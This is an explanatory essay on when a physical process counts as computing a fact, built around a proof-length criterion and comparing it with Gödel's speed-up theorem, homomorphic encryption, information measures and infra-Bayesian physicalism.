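The post is about whether simulating someone could create a new conscious being. It starts from the idea that a computation can run on almost anything, including transistors, paint or people's gestures, as long as there is a rule for interpreting what happens. A computer's usual rule, R, is only one of many. Another is "11 means 1 and 00 means 0, then apply R". On the post's view, there is no point at which a rule becomes too complicated to count, so there is also a valid rule under which the single digit 1 simulates an entire person called Alice. All the information about Alice is then in the rule rather than the digit.

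If every such rule counts, every object is always simulating every possible person. The post concludes that nobody can threaten you by saying they will torture a simulated copy of you, because under some other rule the same transistors simulate a copy having a pleasant time, and both copies existed before anyone switched the machine on.

The commenter replied that you can pair the states of a pebble with the states of a simulated Alice, but you can't do anything with the pairing. If a computer is running an accurate simulation of Alice, you can step through it to find out her favourite ice cream flavour, which is a logical fact given the simulation's starting state and rules. To read the flavour off the pebble, you would need a list pairing its states with hers, and you could only write that list by first running the simulation somewhere else. The commenter argued that a genuine computation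 of a logical fact should make the fact easier to work out than it would be from scratch.

The proof-length criterion makes this precise. Suppose we add axioms to a formal system such as PA that describe a physical process's transition rule and the states it went through. The process has computed a logical fact if the fact's shortest proof with these axioms is shorter than its shortest proof without them. The commenter believed this formulation was new, although others had already suggested requiring interpretations to be simple. The criterion doesn't need a separate simplicity rule, because the interpretation is part of the proof and a complicated one makes the proof long.

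In the comment's informal version of the criterion, you and a friend can both inspect a machine, and you may study it for as long as you like before you speak. The machine has computed a fact if referring to the machine lets you convince your friend of the fact in fewer words. Your preparation time is unlimited because the criterion depends only on whether a short proof exists, not on how hard that proof is to find.

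### How a record replaces a long calculation

Suppose that time passes in ticks and that a number encodes each state of the physical system, as with the programs described earlier. Let S(t) be the state at tick t, and let F be the transition rule. There are three axioms:

- the starting state: S(0) = s₀
- the transition rule: S(t + 1) = F(S(t)) for every t
- the record axiom: S(T) = s

The third comes from looking at the system at tick T. Now write Fᵗ(s₀) for the result of applying F to s₀ t times. PA can define this by the same encoding, without mentioning anything physical. The fact to prove is that applying F to s₀ T times gives s:

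1. At tick 0, S(0) = s₀ = F⁰(s₀).
2. If S(t) = Fᵗ(s₀), then S(t + 1) = F(S(t)) = F(Fᵗ(s₀)) = Fᵗ⁺¹(s₀).
3. By induction, S(t) = Fᵗ(s₀) for every t, and so S(T) = Fᵀ(s₀).
4. By the record axiom, S(T) = s. Therefore Fᵀ(s₀) = s.

The physical system has dropped out of the last line, which is a statement about numbers alone.

The induction takes the same number of symbols whatever T is, and the rest of the proof only needs to include T and the two states. In the most basic notation for PA, T alone would take about T symbols, because the number n is a zero with n "next number" signs in front of it. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, a survey of the field, instead builds numbers from their binary digits by doubling and adding, so a trillion takes 40 digits. The proof therefore grows with the number of digits in T, whereas a proof that writes out the run needs about T steps, here a trillion.

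Step 3 uses induction on a statement about S, a symbol that PA doesn't contain, so this version of the proof needs induction axioms that cover S. Without them, the proof is only a little longer. By one of Pudlák's lemmas, if a system proves that zero has a property and that k + 1 has it whenever k does, then it can prove in about (log n)² symbols that any particular number n has the property.

The proof of the lemma, simplified here, relies on doubling. Call a stretch of x ticks safe if, for every y, whenever the equation S(t) = Fᵗ(s₀) is true up to tick y, it is also true up to tick y + x. By step 2, a stretch of one tick is safe. Two safe stretches end to end make another safe stretch, so stretches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 ticks are safe too. After 39 doublings, the stretch is about 550 billion ticks long, and adding some of the shorter stretches gives exactly a trillion. The argument takes fewer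 than 80 steps, each involving numbers of up to 40 digits.

A record of a long computation doesn't always make a proof much shorter. The final state of the earlier program, which flips a switch a googol times, can be proved in a few lines without writing out the run. Since the criterion compares the aided proof with the shortest unaided one, a record of that state wouldn't shorten the proof.

### The cost of describing the hardware

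People rarely want to know how the physics of a particular circuit unfolds from s₀. They want to know what a program outputs, or what two numbers multiply to, so the proof also has to connect the circuit to the program. Let G be the program's transition rule, and let D be an interpretation that turns physical states into program states, for example by counting a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Suppose that one step of the program takes k ticks. The proof then needs two facts:

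- D(s₀) is the program's starting state, and s₀ is in working order, meaning that every voltage is in its proper range.
- If a physical state x is in working order, then so is the state k ticks later, and D(Fᵏ(x)) = G(D(x)).

The second fact means that running the hardware for k ticks and then interpreting the result gives the same state as interpreting first and then running one step of the program. By induction, the two agree for any number of steps. The record therefore gives the program's final state, which is D(s).

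The comment suggests establishing the second fact by interpreting certain electrical junctions as NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined into any logic circuit. The proof would show from the physics that each junction behaves like a gate, and then that the gates together carry out one step of the program. It would also have to show that the program outputs the product of the two numbers it is given. The proof can take a great many symbols, but the number doesn't depend on how long the machine runs.

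The pebble fails at the second fact. Its interpretation D is a table that pairs each of its states with one of Alice's. To prove that the table follows the rules of her simulation, we have to check line by line that each of her states leads to the next. These checks are already an unaided proof, so including the pebble only makes the proof longer. The pebble does pass the test for facts about its own motion, since the four-step argument works for anything with a transition rule, but we learn nothing about Alice from those facts. The screen that copies from a book also fails, because we can use its transition rule to prove only that the display matches the page.

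The comment illustrates the criterion with a multiplication:

637265729567 × 37265974 = 23748328109134853258

The commenter wrote that it is quicker to convince a friend of this by punching the numbers into a calculator than by handing over the complete long multiplication. But the long multiplication is fairly short. The numbers have 12 and 8 digits, so it takes 96 one-digit products and the addition of eight rows. Pudlák notes that a correct multiplication can be formally proved with a number of symbols at most polynomial in the number of digits. A proof that starts from the physics of a calculator has to cover thousands of transistors, the keys and the display. Under the criterion, the calculator has therefore probably not computed this product.

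The commenter assumes that you know the calculator and can convince your friend that it calculates correctly. A friend who already trusts calculators is easy to convince, but a formal proof has to derive the calculator's correctness from the physics. The commenter later conceded that this derivation might take more steps than the long multiplication, though fewer than some harder calculations the calculator could do.

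Some invented numbers show where the balance might tip. Suppose it takes 1,000 symbols to write out and check one step of the program by hand. The proof about the hardware and the program takes a billion symbols, and stating the starting state and the record takes another 100,000. If the program's output has no shortcut, the lengths compare as follows:

| Steps in the program's run | Symbols in the unaided proof | Symbols in the proof with the record |
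|---|---|---|
| 300 (a long multiplication) | 300,000 | about 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 billion | about 1 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1 quadrillion | about 1 billion |

The two proofs are equally long when the computation takes just over a million steps, or about a millisecond on a machine that runs a billion steps a second. When it takes a trillion steps, or about 17 minutes, the record makes the proof roughly a million times shorter.

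The calculator helps more if we ask for many answers at once. One reader of the comment suggested that a simulation should be able to answer several questions about the thing it simulates, and the proof about the hardware only has to appear once however many answers it supports. With the same invented numbers, proving each product takes 300,000 symbols by hand and 100,000 with a record, so the record saves 200,000. Over a list of 5,000 products, the savings would equal the billion symbols needed for the hardware proof. By this measure, the calculator computes the list as a whole but not any individual product on it.

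### The record already contains the answer

The proof with the record is short for a reason that limits what it can achieve. From the first two axioms alone, we can quickly prove that S(T) = Fᵀ(s₀). Anyone who accepts those axioms can therefore replace one side with the other, and the statements

S(T) = s and Fᵀ(s₀) = s

follow from each other in a few lines. The first is the record axiom and the second is the mathematical fact we wanted to prove. So adding the record to the axioms amounts to adding the answer.

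The first two axioms contribute little by themselves. They give the name S to a sequence that PA can already define, and we can turn a proof that uses them into an ordinary proof in PA by replacing S(t) with Fᵗ(s₀) everywhere. The important saving has to come from the record, and this puts a limit on it. Let U be the length of the shortest unaided proof that Fᵀ(s₀) = s. Given any proof that uses the record, we can put this unaided proof at the beginning, add a few lines to derive the record from it, and leave the rest as it was. Later lines can refer back to the record as often as they like, so we pay for it only once. For every statement φ,

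length of φ's proof without the record ≤ length with the record + U + a few lines.

This holds for every theorem, including those with no obvious connection to the machine. A record of a trillion-step run could help prove thousands of other results, but it can't shorten the proof of any one of them by more than about U symbols.

We can't justify the record within the formal system without doing the calculation, so the justification has to come from someone who looked at the machine. If they misread it, the proof is just as short and every step is still valid, but the conclusion is false. A cosmic ray that flips a bit has the same effect even when the reading is accurate. The record is then true, but the axiom that gives the transition rule is false, because the machine didn't follow that rule for one tick. In both cases the axioms contradict PA, but to derive the contradiction we generally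 have to work out what the machine should have shown.

Someone who doubts the axioms can put a probability on each doubt and add them up. Suppose you give a 0.01% probability that the machine started in the wrong state, 0.1% that it broke the transition rule at some point, and 0.01% that you misread the result. The probability that something went wrong is at most the sum, 0.12%. If your probabilities are consistent with the short proof, you should be at least 99.88% sure of the answer. You could be surer, since a faulty machine might still show the right number.

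### Why Gödel's speed-up theorem does not help

Logicians know of axioms that shorten proofs far more than this. First-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic is also about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. In 1936 Gödel announced that some theorems of each order have much shorter proofs in the next order up, and that no computable function limits the difference. In other words, if you know that a theorem has a second-order proof of 100 steps, no general method can determine how far to search for its first-order proof, even if you also know that one exists.

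Gödel never published a proof of this result. According to Buss's talk *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Andrzej Mostowski proved it in 1952 for proofs measured in symbols, and so did Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*. Gödel had instead counted steps, each of which can contain a formula of any length. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps.

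A well-known example shows how an extra axiom can shorten a proof. Consider the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. If PA had such a proof, it could also prove that the proof exists, which would refute the sentence and make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists and the sentence is true. PA can then prove the sentence by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but this takes at least a googolplex symbols. With "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom, the argument from consistency above proves the sentence, and it should take at most a few pages to write out formally.

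Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that almost any new axiom has this power. Let T be a theory such as PA and let α be the new axiom. Their theorem requires that T together with "not α" is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell which sentences it proves. The conclusion is that no computable function f limits how much α shortens proofs. Pudlák gives the argument, which is very short:

1. Suppose there is such an f, so that any theorem of T with a proof of n symbols from T and α has a proof of at most f(n) symbols from T alone.
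2. Take any sentence θ. With α as an axiom, "α or θ" has a very short proof, because it follows at once from α. Its length n depends only on how long α and θ are.
3. If T and "not α" together prove θ, then T alone proves "α or θ". By step 1, it does so in at most f(n) symbols.
4. A program can therefore decide whether T and "not α" prove θ. It computes f(n) and searches all the proofs in T up to that length for one of "α or θ".
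5. This contradicts the assumption that T together with "not α" is undecidable, so there is no such f.

Now let α be a true record, and let T be PA with the axioms for the starting state and the transition rule. T already proves α, by a long proof that writes out the run. T together with "not α" is therefore inconsistent and proves every sentence, so a program that always answers "yes" correctly decides which sentences are provable there. The theorem doesn't apply, and the inequality above gives a computable limit on the saving, with f(n) equal to n plus U and a few lines. Step 2 would still work for a record, but a short proof of "α or θ" doesn't help decide θ when α is already a theorem.

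If a theory contains some basic arithmetic, the theorem covers every new axiom that the theory can't already prove. *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic* (Daoud and Pakhomov, 2025) lists this among the standard examples of speed-up, but its own result shows that a speed-up doesn't always require new theorems. The paper compares two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Both sets prove exactly the same sentences. One includes induction, and the other has a separate axiom for every prime p, which states that each number leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1 when divided by p.

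Their test sentences state roughly that you can divide any number, with a remainder, by any number up to 2^(2ⁿ). A carefully constructed formula can express this in length polynomial in n. The system with induction proves it quickly. The other system needs axioms for very large primes, and since it has no multiplication, the axiom for a prime p must contain a sum with p terms. Induction shortens the proof by an amount that is double exponential in a power of n.

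Both sets of axioms are infinite, however, while a record is a single sentence. The comment describes an axiom schema that covers all the machine's states, so we can also consider infinitely many records. If a machine runs forever and has a record for every tick, no single U limits the saving. But a proof with L symbols can't mention a tick much later than 2ᴸ, because it has to write the tick's number. We can replace all the records it uses by writing out the run up to that point. If each tick adds only a few symbols to the machine's state, the unaided proof is at most exponentially longer. That is a large saving, but it has a computable limit, unlike the savings in Gödel's theorem.

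### Statements that have no short proof

So far, we have called the unaided proof of a program's output long only because nobody knows a shorter one. To be sure that a record shortens the proof, we would have to show that no short unaided proof exists. Pudlák explains that logicians can do this only for artificial statements or in very weak systems. For example, nobody can rule out that the true sentence of the form "the googol-th digit of pi is d" has a one-page proof in PA.

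We don't know whether records help with long computations in general. Suppose that whenever a program halts after T steps, PA has a proof of its output whose length is polynomial in the number of digits of T and the length of the program and its input. Anyone who guessed the right proof could then check the result of an exponentially long calculation in polynomial time, so NP would contain every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Few complexity theorists expect this, but nobody has ruled it out. If PA did have such short proofs, using a record could never do much better than the shortest proof without one.

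Pudlák describes one exception, also about consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that PA has no proof of "0 = 1" with n symbols or fewer. By Gödel's theorem, PA can't prove Con(n) for every n at once, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n. Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pudlák in 1986 showed that these proofs have to grow with n. For some fixed ε > 0, every PA proof of Con(n) has more than n^ε symbols. The argument uses D(n), the googolplex sentence with n in place of a googolplex. D(n) is true exactly when D(n) has no proof in PA with n symbols or fewer.

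1. If PA is consistent, every proof of D(n) has more than n symbols, for the reason given above.
2. PA can go through the same reasoning. If D(n) did have a proof of at most n symbols, PA could verify it in at most f(n) symbols, where f is a polynomial, and the result would be a contradiction of roughly that length. So PA proves "if Con(f(n)) then D(n)", leaving aside a constant factor, and the proof is short because n appears in it only as a number.
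3. We can therefore turn any proof of Con(f(n)) into a proof of D(n) by adding a few symbols. Since D(n) needs more than n symbols, Con(f(n)) needs almost as many.

If f(n) were n³, for example, the proof of Con(m) would need about m^(1/3) symbols, or a million when m is 10^18. The best known bound is n/(log n)², for a version of logic in which a proof may name an object once it has shown that one exists.

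The proofs don't have to be much longer than this. Pudlák found that a number of symbols polynomial in n is enough, whereas checking every string of up to n symbols would mean checking more than 50ⁿ strings for an alphabet of 50 symbols. The shorter proofs are possible because PA can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, though not for all sentences of arithmetic, and the length of a proof limits how complex its sentences can be. PA can therefore show that every line of a proof with up to n symbols is true, so "0 = 1" can't be one of them.

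Suppose a machine with unlimited memory checks all those strings and halts with the message "no contradiction found". Its state doesn't change after it halts, so the record can describe that state at any later time that is easy to write, such as tick 100^(2n). The aided proof then has a fixed part about the hardware and a part that grows only with the number of digits in n, while every unaided proof in PA has more than n^ε symbols. For large enough n, the aided proof is therefore shorter than every possible unaided proof, including any not yet found, and the computation meets the criterion.

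Nobody could run the machine, though. When n is only 100, there are about 10^170 strings to check. If the part about the hardware takes a billion symbols, the lower bound guarantees a saving only when n^ε is more than a billion. The search grows exponentially with n while the unaided proof grows polynomially, so anyone who wanted to establish Con(n) would write out the proof instead of building the machine.

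A machine that checks this proof, instead of searching through all the strings, adds almost nothing if its record establishes only that PA has some proof of Con(n). PA can show this by itself, in a number of symbols that grows only with the number of digits in n. Either PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including Con(n), or it is consistent and a check of all the strings would be a proof. The difficult step is from "PA proves Con(n)" to Con(n) itself, which requires some confidence that what PA proves is true. The searching machine avoids this step because it looks for contradictions directly.

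A new mathematical axiom helps much more than either machine. If we add "PA is consistent" to PA, Con(n) follows for every n by putting n into the general statement, whereas a record of the search covers only values up to the limit the machine was set to check. Standard set theory already proves that PA is consistent, so these statements are hard to prove only in PA and similar systems.

The same problem arises in set theory with statements about its own consistency. Pudlák compares ZF, the usual axioms for sets, with Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which also covers collections too large to be sets but proves nothing new about sets. Let N be a tower of n twos, such as 2^(2^(2^(2^2))) when n is 5. GB can prove that ZF has no proof of a contradiction with N symbols or fewer, and the length of the GB proof is polynomial in n. Any proof of the same statement in ZF has at least N^ε symbols, for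 some constant ε > 0. When n is 5, N has 19,729 digits, so no physical machine could count the strings of N symbols.

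## Does the proof-length criterion pick out the right physical processes?

The proof-length criterion correctly counts a computer that has worked through a trillion steps as computing, and correctly excludes a pebble that somebody has merely relabelled. It does worse with machines that search for an answer, and some of its classifications depend on the axioms we start from.

### Can labels play chess?

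The pebble example resembles a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind that a waterfall can play chess. Hilary Putnam and John Searle put forward different versions of the argument, which Aaronson describes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. For any n starting states of the waterfall, s₁ to sₙ, the laws of physics take each sᵢ to a different final state tᵢ. Any program that rearranges the numbers from 1 to n, which could encode chess moves, turns each i into some σ(i). If we label each sᵢ with i and each tᵢ with σ(i), the waterfall runs that program under these labels. Searle concluded that everything behaves intelligently under some description, so we can learn nothing about minds from this kind of intelligence.

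The waterfall fails the proof-length test for the same reason as the pebble. The labels on its final states are a complete list of the program's answers, and showing that the labels are correct requires a proof that gets no help from the waterfall.

A reader of the comment that proposed the criterion pointed out that the calculation could happen during the interpretation. For example, the rule for reading the pebble might simulate Alice from scratch and report the result. But the proof would have to include the steps of that simulation, so the pebble still wouldn't shorten it. The same is true of a program that generates a simulated person from random noise, with a waterfall as the source of the noise. We can learn what noise went in from a record of the waterfall, but we still have to prove what the program does with it.

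The reader also thought that whether something is a simulation depends on the observer. A description in Chinese is no use to someone who can't read Chinese, and a simulation in an unknown programming language might look like gibberish. The commenter replied that this doesn't matter, because the facts to be proved are fully specified mathematical statements. A short proof exists if someone who knew the language could write one.

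The criterion is vaguer about which object did the calculation. If a calculator passes, so does the calculator together with its desk, because a proof doesn't have to use the axioms about the desk. A screen that copies numbers from a book is also part of a system that passes, if that system includes the person who worked out the numbers. To find out which part did the calculation, we would have to keep removing parts until the proof got longer.

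### Do the verdicts depend on the axioms?

Countless formal versions of physics make the same predictions, and the reader objected that a proof might be short in one and long in another. The reader borrowed an image from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. To describe irregular black spots on a white surface, we can lay a fine square mesh over the surface and say which squares are black. A triangular mesh would also work, and either might give the simpler description.

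The commenter replied that switching systems lengthens a proof by at most a fixed amount. If your axioms for physics prove each of mine, you can turn any of my proofs into one of yours by putting the proofs of my axioms at the front. The commenter compared this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. That length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translation program.

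In the earlier invented example, where each step took 1,000 symbols to prove by hand, using the record began to save symbols after about a million steps. If translating the axioms adds another 10 billion symbols, the savings begin after about 11 million steps. A machine that runs a billion steps a second reaches that point in about a hundredth of a second, so the choice of system hardly matters for long runs.

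For an individual fact, however, even a fixed increase in proof length can change whether a calculator counts as having computed it. If we added any one product to PA as an axiom, its unaided proof would be a single line, so no calculator would count as having computed it. The increase also stays fixed only if one system's axioms are few enough to prove them all once in the other. Daoud and Pakhomov's two systems for addition have infinitely many axioms each, and moving a proof from one to the other can make it double exponentially longer.

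A stronger system can remove the advantage of a record altogether. The imaginary machine that searches for short contradictions in PA passes the test when we measure proofs in PA, but the same machine with the same history fails when we measure them in set theory, which proves that PA is consistent. We therefore have to say that a process has computed a fact relative to a particular system. This doesn't make the criterion depend on the observer in the way the reader feared, because people who agree on the system will agree on the verdict.

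The commenter also suggested a way to avoid choosing a theory of physics. We could record the system's states, and the shortest program that prints the recording would serve as the transition rule. But this method can count a system as having computed something it only copied. Suppose a screen shows a million digits of pi copied from a book. The shortest program that prints the recording probably calculates pi. If we use that program as the screen's transition rule, a record of the screen gives a short proof of the program's output, so the screen counts as having computed pi.

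### What if nobody can find the key?

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, so it looks like gibberish to anyone without the key. In 2009, Craig Gentry announced the first method that could handle any computation. Aaronson asks what such methods imply for debates about the meaning of computations.

Suppose a computer runs an encrypted simulation of Alice, and somebody destroys every copy of the key. On the commenter's view, the computer is still simulating her. The proof starts with the key, without deriving it. It then shows that the key decrypts the computer's first state into Alice's starting state, and that each operation on the encrypted data matches a step of the simulation. The usual induction then leads from the computer's final state to her favourite flavour. A key of a few thousand digits adds little to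 the length of a long proof, even if finding it by trial and error would take longer than the age of the universe.

A long enough key could turn the pebble's states into Alice's, but using it would not shorten the proof. A one-time pad is a key as long as the message, with a separate random digit to add to each digit of the text. For any encrypted text and any message of the same length, some pad turns one into the other, but writing down that pad takes as many symbols as writing down the message. A short key would almost certainly not work. There are only 2^1000 keys of 1,000 bits, so the chance that any of them turns a random million-bit record into one particular simulation is at most 2^1000 × 2^−1,000,000, or 2^−999,000.

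The lost key has also led to an argument about consciousness:

1. Suppose that a digital computer can be conscious. An encrypted computer with the key beside it should then be conscious too, since decrypting its output gives the same results.
2. Moving the key away a centimetre at a time, up to a light-year, shouldn't make any difference.
3. Nor should destroying it.
4. The encrypted mind then knows things, such as what it is experiencing, that someone with complete knowledge of the present physical state could not work out in any feasible time.

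According to the argument, minds go beyond physics in what they know. Either they go beyond reality too, or reality contains more information or more computing power than physics does.

The proof-length criterion fits the first three steps, because it gives the same result for the encrypted run wherever the key is. But it doesn't support the conclusion. If a short proof leads from the computer's physical state to what Alice would say, then that state determines what she would say, however hard the proof is to find. One critic similarly argued that the state of the air and the light determines what an observer of a rainbow sees, even if nobody could feasibly calculate it. The author replied that it isn't clear that rainbows are so hard to calculate, and that if they are, they raise the same puzzle. So the two disagree about whether physics has to determine a fact efficiently or only has to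 determine it.

### A stone that bears the right numbers

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding the two factors had reportedly taken "three years of Sundays". If weathering had by chance carved those two numbers into a stone long before Cole, the stone would have saved him that time, although it hadn't computed anything.

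The stone rightly fails the test. Anyone who reads it can prove in a few lines that 2^67 − 1 has factors, but the unaided proof can begin by writing down the same two numbers, just as the proof about Alice can begin by writing down the key. The stone therefore shortens the proof by at most the 21 digits of the factors, and not even by that much if the proof has to include the record axiom. The informal version of the test, in which you try to convince a friend in as few words as possible, is more likely to give the wrong answer, because pointing at the stone takes fewer words than reading out 21 digits. The saving would be much larger if the stone bore a complete proof of a hard theorem.

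Cole also fails the proof-length criterion. A record of his notebooks shortens the proof no more than the stone does, and the same is true of a record of a computer that spends a year factoring a larger number. The factors are a certificate, a piece of data that lets anyone check a statement quickly, however the data was found. Whenever a fact has a short certificate, its proof is already short without a record of any process, so under this criterion no process can count as having computed the fact.

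The proof-length criterion treats some of a program's "no" answers differently from its "yes" answers, although the program does the same kind of work for both. For example, a program might check whether a logical formula can be made true by trying every assignment of values to its variables. If it finds one that works, that assignment is already a short proof, so the program doesn't count as having computed the "yes" answer. If none works, there may be no short proof of that. A record of a long enough run would then shorten the proof, so the program would count as having computed the "no" answer.

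We could try to repair the criterion by measuring the time needed to find a proof instead of the proof's length. Cole's notebooks would then count, because they save later readers from repeating the search, but the stone would also count, because it would save them just as much work. The encrypted simulation would no longer count, because nobody could find the key. To distinguish the notebooks from the stone, we need to know why the numbers are there.

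### When the record is false

Suppose a calculator adds 6288 and 1048, and somebody misreads the 7336 on the display as 7337. If we add the misreading and a correct description of the calculator to the axioms of PA, we get a contradiction. With the invented numbers, deriving it takes about a billion symbols, most of them about the hardware. A contradiction implies every statement, so every statement then has a proof of about that length. Under the criterion, the calculator would count as having computed every theorem with a longer unaided proof, including the outputs of trillion-step programs that it never ran.

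If the misreading concerns a trillion-step run, deriving the contradiction may take a quadrillion symbols, while deriving the wrong answer from the record takes about a billion. LaVictoire's scores wouldn't expose the mistake either. They compare the length of a statement's proof with the length of its negation's proof, so the wrong answer would score 0.999999.

Requiring the axioms to be true deals with misreadings, but a true transition rule is hard to state because something outside a machine can always disturb it. In the 17 minutes of a trillion-step run, light travels 300 million kilometres, twice the distance to the Sun, so a description that guaranteed the result from physics alone would have to cover everything within that distance of the machine. Otherwise we need an extra axiom that nothing interfered.

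If something interfered with the machine, the axioms have to include it. If two faults happened to cancel out and leave the right answer on the screen, the proof would have to show that they cancelled, which could take as long as doing the calculation by hand. If it did, the machine would fail the test, which seems right for an answer that is correct by luck.

### Could the decoder do without the machine?

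Aaronson uses a different test for the waterfall. To get chess moves from it, we would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into a starting state and read a good move off the final state. Aaronson conjectures that for every chess algorithm that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good algorithm that doesn't use one and needs similar time and memory.

Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they try to identify the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. They count a problem as hardest if an algorithm with access to its answers can solve all the others, but they restrict that algorithm, for example to a very small memory. Without such a restriction, a polynomial-time algorithm could ignore the answers and solve the other problems by itself, so every problem would count as hardest. Aaronson concludes that a claim that two computations are equivalent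 means something only if the method of translation is too weak to do either computation alone.

This test handles Cole's case better than the proof-length criterion does. A machine that factors large numbers quickly is useful because we know of no algorithm that does so on an ordinary computer, whereas an algorithm could store the factors on the stone. But the test applies to whole classes of questions. We can't use it to tell whether a machine computed one particular product, because an algorithm could store that too. The test also assumes a reasonable way of writing the inputs. If we wrote every number as a list of its prime factors, factoring would take no work.

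Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, start from a definition close to the condition that connected hardware to a program in the previous section. Let g describe how an abstract machine changes over time, and f how a physical system does. An encoding φ assigns each machine state y a set of physical states, and these sets don't overlap. The system emulates the machine if

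f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

If the system is in one of the states for y at time t, then at time t′ it is in one of the states for whatever y has become.

Under this definition, a single system can emulate infinitely many machines. A universal computer takes a program p and an input x. If we consider only starting states in which p is a chess program, the system is a chess machine, and other choices of p make it other machines. Wolpert and Korbel accept this, but note that people usually also want to prevent the real computation from being hidden in the encoding or decoding. They suggest requiring both to run in polynomial time. This excludes the stone, which never changes and so can't turn a number into its factors unless the encoding has already done the factoring. It allows an encrypted run, because a fast decoding exists even if nobody knows the key.

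Wolpert and Korbel's definition of emulation and the proof-length criterion classify some fluid flows differently. Researchers have constructed idealised flows in which a particle reaches a certain region if and only if a given program halts. Wolpert and Korbel don't count these flows as emulations, because nothing in them corresponds to the program's output or to each of its steps. But a record that the particle reached the region could give a short proof that the program halts, so the flow could meet the proof-length criterion for that one fact.

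### How much information is on the display?

Information theory seems a natural place to look for the difference between a calculator and a stone. One attempt to define knowledge in physical terms, without first deciding which objects are agents or computers, begins with mutual information. For two variables A and B, it is

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

where the entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a computer in a shipping container uses a camera to locate an object and stores the position. If we repeat this many times with the object in different places, the mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position is high. But light from the object also strikes the computer's case and leaves tiny traces there, so the case can have high mutual information with the position too. The author concludes that knowledge requires information, but that the information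 must also be useful and accessible.

Mutual information fails as a measure when the fact is mathematical. The factors of 2^67 − 1 are the same every time we repeat the experiment, so their entropy is zero. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so the stone, the notebook and a working computer all carry zero bits of information about the factors. Choosing a new number to factor each time doesn't solve the problem. If we multiply two random primes and write down the product, it contains all the information about which primes we chose, even before anyone factors it.

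A commenter on that work proposed counting only the questions that somebody could answer with limited effort. This puts a chemistry textbook ahead of the raw data behind it, although the data could answer more questions in principle. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give limited effort a precise form. They consider programs P that can assign probabilities to data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

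|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, the length is called the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited time can find. The other term is then the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

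Under this definition, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from random bits. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the output's ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, the entropy of such outputs is nearly as large as the whole string, while the epiplexity is close to constant. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a related measure, predictive V-information, under which computation can also make hidden structure available. But when information is defined by the length of programs with no time limit, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that no algorithm can reliably create a string that has a lot of information about another.

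A measure that counts program length under a time limit can also give a positive value to a mathematical fact. Suppose a slow program prints a million digits, and no short program prints them quickly. An observer with little time then needs about as many bits to specify the digits as if they were random, but almost none after seeing them on a display. The measure is of little use for a single yes-or-no answer, because a program can contain that one bit.

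But this depends on what an observer can learn from the process, so it has the same weakness as measuring how long it takes to find a proof. A stone that happened to have the million digits on it would be as informative as the display, and an encrypted run would look like noise to the observer.

### Would the world have looked different?

If 2^67 − 1 had had different factors, Cole's notebooks would have contained different numbers, but the marks on the stone would have been the same. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, builds this kind of dependence into his model of an inference device, which covers anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls. The device has a setup X, such as the question someone asks it, and a yes-or-no answer Y, and both depend on u, the whole history of the universe. The device infers a quantity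 Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

Under Wolpert's definition, a forecaster can infer whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if there are questions about it that she answers correctly in every possible history in which someone asks them. Wolpert contrasts her with a rock on the Moon. Some formal theories let us say that the rock knows whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on the sunlight, but a rock can't answer questions. The definition is still generous because, as Wolpert notes, it counts a device as inferring something even when its answer is right by accident because it was set up for a different question.

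Γ must also take at least two values, so a device can't infer a fact that is the same in every history. A calculator can infer the product of whatever numbers somebody types, since that product varies between histories, but no device can infer the factors of 2^67 − 1.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel remove this restriction by considering hypotheses about the physical world and the outputs of programs together, including outputs that are mathematically impossible. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy explains the main idea informally, saying that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different.

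This comparison makes sense only if a hypothesis leaves the program's output open. Kosoy and Appel therefore use sets of probability distributions, which needn't give each possible output a definite probability. With a single distribution, their theory would imply that more or less every program is always running.

For example, the calculator gets the parity of Q right 99% of the time. The probability distributions for its display if Q is even and if Q is odd therefore overlap by 1% + 1% = 2%, so the universe is running the parity calculation with a probability of at least 98%. A stone with "even" carved on it by chance would look the same whether Q was even or odd, so the two distributions would overlap completely and the stone would give no reason to think that the calculation was running.

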